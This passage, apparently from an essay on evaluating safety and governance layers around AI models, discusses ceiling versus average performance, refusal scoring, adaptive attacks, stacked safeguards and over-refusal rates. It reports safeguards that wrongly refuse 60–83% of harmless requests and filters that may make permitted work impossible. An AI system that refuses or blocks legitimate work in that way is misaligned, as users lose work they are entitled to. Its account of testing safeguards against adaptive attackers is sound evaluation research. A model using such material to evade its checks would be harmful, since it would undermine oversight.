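The layers look identical when the AI gets one try per task, but with 100 tries the random layer hardly lowers its upper-bound capability, while the other halves it.

Research on training has found that a model's average performance can rise while its ceiling falls. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training that rewarded right answers. The trained models did better on one try, but the originals overtook them given enough tries. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 tries.

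Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a smaller model during such training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the training problems, its success rate on one try rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but its rate of success at least once in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tracked which problems the model became able or unable to solve. It gained some that the original model never solved, but lost a larger number. The net figure doesn't show those gains, just as layer B's average doesn't show its losses. The method isn't specific to training, so testers could use it to compare a model's performance with and without an outer layer.

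Success over many tries can also overstate ability, because a model may guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in one set. The original model had answered 25 of them correctly at least once, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. A user also has to recognise the right answer among 256 candidates, so the measure describes the ceiling for someone who can check answers well, such as a programmer with thorough tests.

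### Domains and refusals

A loss confined to one domain can disappear in an average, as it did when Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures.

Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test for such cases. For each domain, it takes the share of changed answers that are losses and calculates

(share lost − 0.5) / √(0.25 / (*b* + *c*)).

It then picks the domain with the largest value and simulates coin tosses to see how often chance alone would produce a maximum that high. Layer B's changes show no overall decline, since only 43% of them are losses. But if we treat the hardest tasks as their own domain, the value there is about 9.5, far higher than chance would plausibly produce.

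The simulation matters because anyone who looks at enough domains will eventually find a bad one by chance. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), one model was right where another was wrong on six items, and the reverse never happened. That split has a *p*-value of 0.03 on its own, but adjusting for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.125, which is not significant.

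Refusals complicate all of these counts. Suppose a system refuses 100 of 1,000 tasks and gets 765 of the rest right, and a weaker model gets 40 of the refused tasks right. The score is 76.5% if refusals count as failures, 80.5% if the weaker model's answers count, and 85% if the evaluator leaves out the refused tasks. Leaving them out rewards a layer for refusing difficult tasks. The other two scores are both reasonable, but they apply to different users, since only some have access to the weaker model. An evaluator can avoid the problem by publishing all three scores and the number of refusals.

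### What to compare the layer with

A layer that blocks or replaces answers should at least do better than one that intervenes at random. Suppose layers A and B each intervene on 300 of the 1,000 tasks. A random layer that intervened on as many tasks, and spoiled every hard answer it intervened on, would lose about 30 of the bare model's 100 hard successes. Layer A lost 2, so it can distinguish good hard answers from bad ones. Layer B lost 90, three times as many as the random layer, so it seems to react to difficulty itself.

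If the layer uses a second model as a reviewer or fallback, testers should also run that model alone. Claude did slightly better alone than when it reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, so those reviews are not clear evidence of successful correction. When a filter diverts tasks to a fallback, the fallback's own score on those tasks shows how much of the strong model's lead the user has lost.

A fair comparison also gives the bare model the same extra time. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. For models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling worked better when each method could use the same amount of text. A self-correction loop can therefore improve on a single answer but do worse than repeated sampling given the same resources.

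Matching the time given to each method is difficult because methods with the same number of rounds can do different amounts of work. *BiVerify* (2026) gave the correction methods it compared the same first answer and a limit of three rounds, but let the number of model and tool calls per round vary by method.

Extra attempts can also make a layer look more effective than it is. In one of Yuan's comparisons, an annotator accepted at least one of the layer's three versions but not the answer produced without the layer on 49 prompts, and accepted only the answer without the layer on 7. When only the layer's full rewrites were counted, the numbers were 30 and 26.

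### Adaptive attackers and stronger models

Testers who want to know how bad the outputs of a system behind a governance layer can get should adapt their attacks to that layer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that a safeguard's measured strength depends on the attacker, the model it protects and the other safeguards around it.

If adaptive attacks succeed more often, the developer will probably make the layer stricter or add another one. The developer then needs to retest the permitted tasks with every layer in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards separately and predicted that together they would wrongly refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but the actual figure was 83%. Either figure would make a product unusable, and the gap shows that adding up the results of separate tests can understate what legitimate users lose.

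It also helps to test a layer at many thresholds. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) points out that a result at one threshold can't show whether a layer is badly adjusted or faces a real trade-off. The paper measured 16 configurations of safeguards on one model. Twelve were worse overall than some other configuration, and none of the remaining four combined few successful attacks with few wrongful refusals. This supports the limitation view for those safeguards. But as the paper notes, failing to find a good configuration shows only that one is hard to reach, and a combination outside its original grid did better.

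Like a weak reviewer, any fixed layer can go from correcting a model to limiting it as the model improves. Layer A fixes 40% of wrong answers (120 of 300) and spoils 1.4% of right ones (10 of 700). If a later model got 970 of the 1,000 tasks right and those rates stayed the same, the layer would fix 12 answers and spoil 14. To test for this, a developer would run the layer on several generations of models without changing its rules, thresholds or fallback. If the developer upgrades the layer each time, a good result may show only that the upgrades worked. Some fixed layers may do better with stronger models, as Peters-Gill and colleagues' protocol tended to do.

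### Measuring the floor and ceiling separately

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how one set of tasks can separately measure a model's floor and ceiling. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built around a question that at least one strong model had got wrong.

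The ceiling measures whether a model can succeed at least once in several tries. The floor measures whether it succeeds consistently, both on repeats of the same question and on close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models.

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four, by family | 100% |
| Consistent success, by family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

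Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Some gap is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

This design would suit outer layers meant to fix honest mistakes. If a layer raised the consistent score from 86% to 95% and left the ceiling at 100%, it would be correcting errors. But testers can't detect damage to the best models' most advanced abilities with a test on which those models already reach 100%, so they would have to pair it with much harder tasks. The exam also contains no hostile users. Its floor measures how reliably a model answers easy questions, which is weak evidence of the worst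 output an attacker could get.

Repeated runs are just as useful on harder tests. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in each of three runs, while there were only 16 that GPT-6-Sol solved every time. Their first-run scores had overlapping margins of error, so a single run wouldn't have clearly separated the two models.

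No sample can establish the worst case. If a layer lets nothing bad through in 3,000 random tests, the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, and a single failure may do more harm than hundreds of others. A proof can cover every case for an exact rule, such as a payment limit, but otherwise testers can report only the worst output they found and how much effort they put into finding it.

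A measured ceiling may be too low, because better prompting might raise the score. Suppose a bare model scores 60 on hard tasks with an ordinary prompt and 80 with an expert one, and a layer caps the score at 65. Testers who used only the ordinary prompt would miss the 15-point loss that appears with the expert prompt. Testers may also overstate the loss if a prompt developed for the bare model triggers the layer needlessly and a small change in wording would avoid it. They therefore need to put the same effort into finding the best prompts for the model with the layer and without it.

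A layer will also look better than it is when its own checker scores the answers, because the scoring repeats the checker's mistakes. When the checker inside Yuan's layer also graded the 7B model's answers, the layer gained 81 compliant answers. The gain fell to 54 under the corrected checker, then rose to 75 once the layer counted characters the same way as that checker. An independent grader avoids this problem, especially one that tests whether the answer works.

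### Which tests have researchers run?

Many evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report both safety and usefulness for a model with an external layer, but they mostly measure usefulness by how often the model completes ordinary tasks. *ChainCaps* (2026) tested a layer that sits between an agent and its tools, using five frontier models from different developers. Attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without the layer, depending on the model, and less than 5% of the time with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of harmless tasks. This is strong evidence that one layer can protect several models without disrupting routine work. But tasks that agents almost always complete are too easy to show whether the layer lowers their best performance.

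Tasks can also be too hard. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tested safeguards for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The unprotected agent almost never completed the harmless tasks, so success rates couldn't show how much the safeguards reduced its capability. The paper instead measured how often each safeguard wrongly stopped a harmless task. This false positive rate doesn't show whether a better agent could have done anything valuable with the blocked steps.

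Other studies don't run both systems on the same tasks. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its layer stopped 6 of 54 harmless tasks and let through 9 of 117 attempts to get around its rules. Claude Opus 5 stopped 1 of 30 harmless tasks and let through 53 of 59 attempts. The paper calls the comparison "directional" because the samples differ, so nobody can count which tasks the layer gained or lost. The paper also corrects its first estimate, because a review found that the real system would have allowed 5 of the 11 harmless tasks that a model of the layer had refused.

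Anthropic's comparison of Fable and Mythos is still the closest thing to a full test. It uses the same weights on the same tasks and includes extensive attack testing. But Anthropic published averages, not the answers gained and lost or the best of many tries. Jin and colleagues measured the best of 16 tries, with a weak critic advising a strong model, but didn't test that system against attackers.

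No published study appears to have tested a misuse filter against adaptive attacks and also measured the model's best result over many attempts at hard, permitted tasks with that filter in place. There also seem to be no studies that compare such a filter with a layer that intervenes at random, or that test one fixed layer across several generations of frontier models.

A developer that can switch its own filters on and off could easily do much of this. Anthropic could ask outside biologists to choose 200 difficult research questions that its policy permits, then run the same weights on each question 50 times with the biology classifiers and 50 times without them. If the filtered system eventually solved nearly everything the unfiltered one did, the classifiers would mostly be causing delay. If it failed all 50 times on questions the unfiltered system solved, the classifiers would be making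 permitted work impossible.
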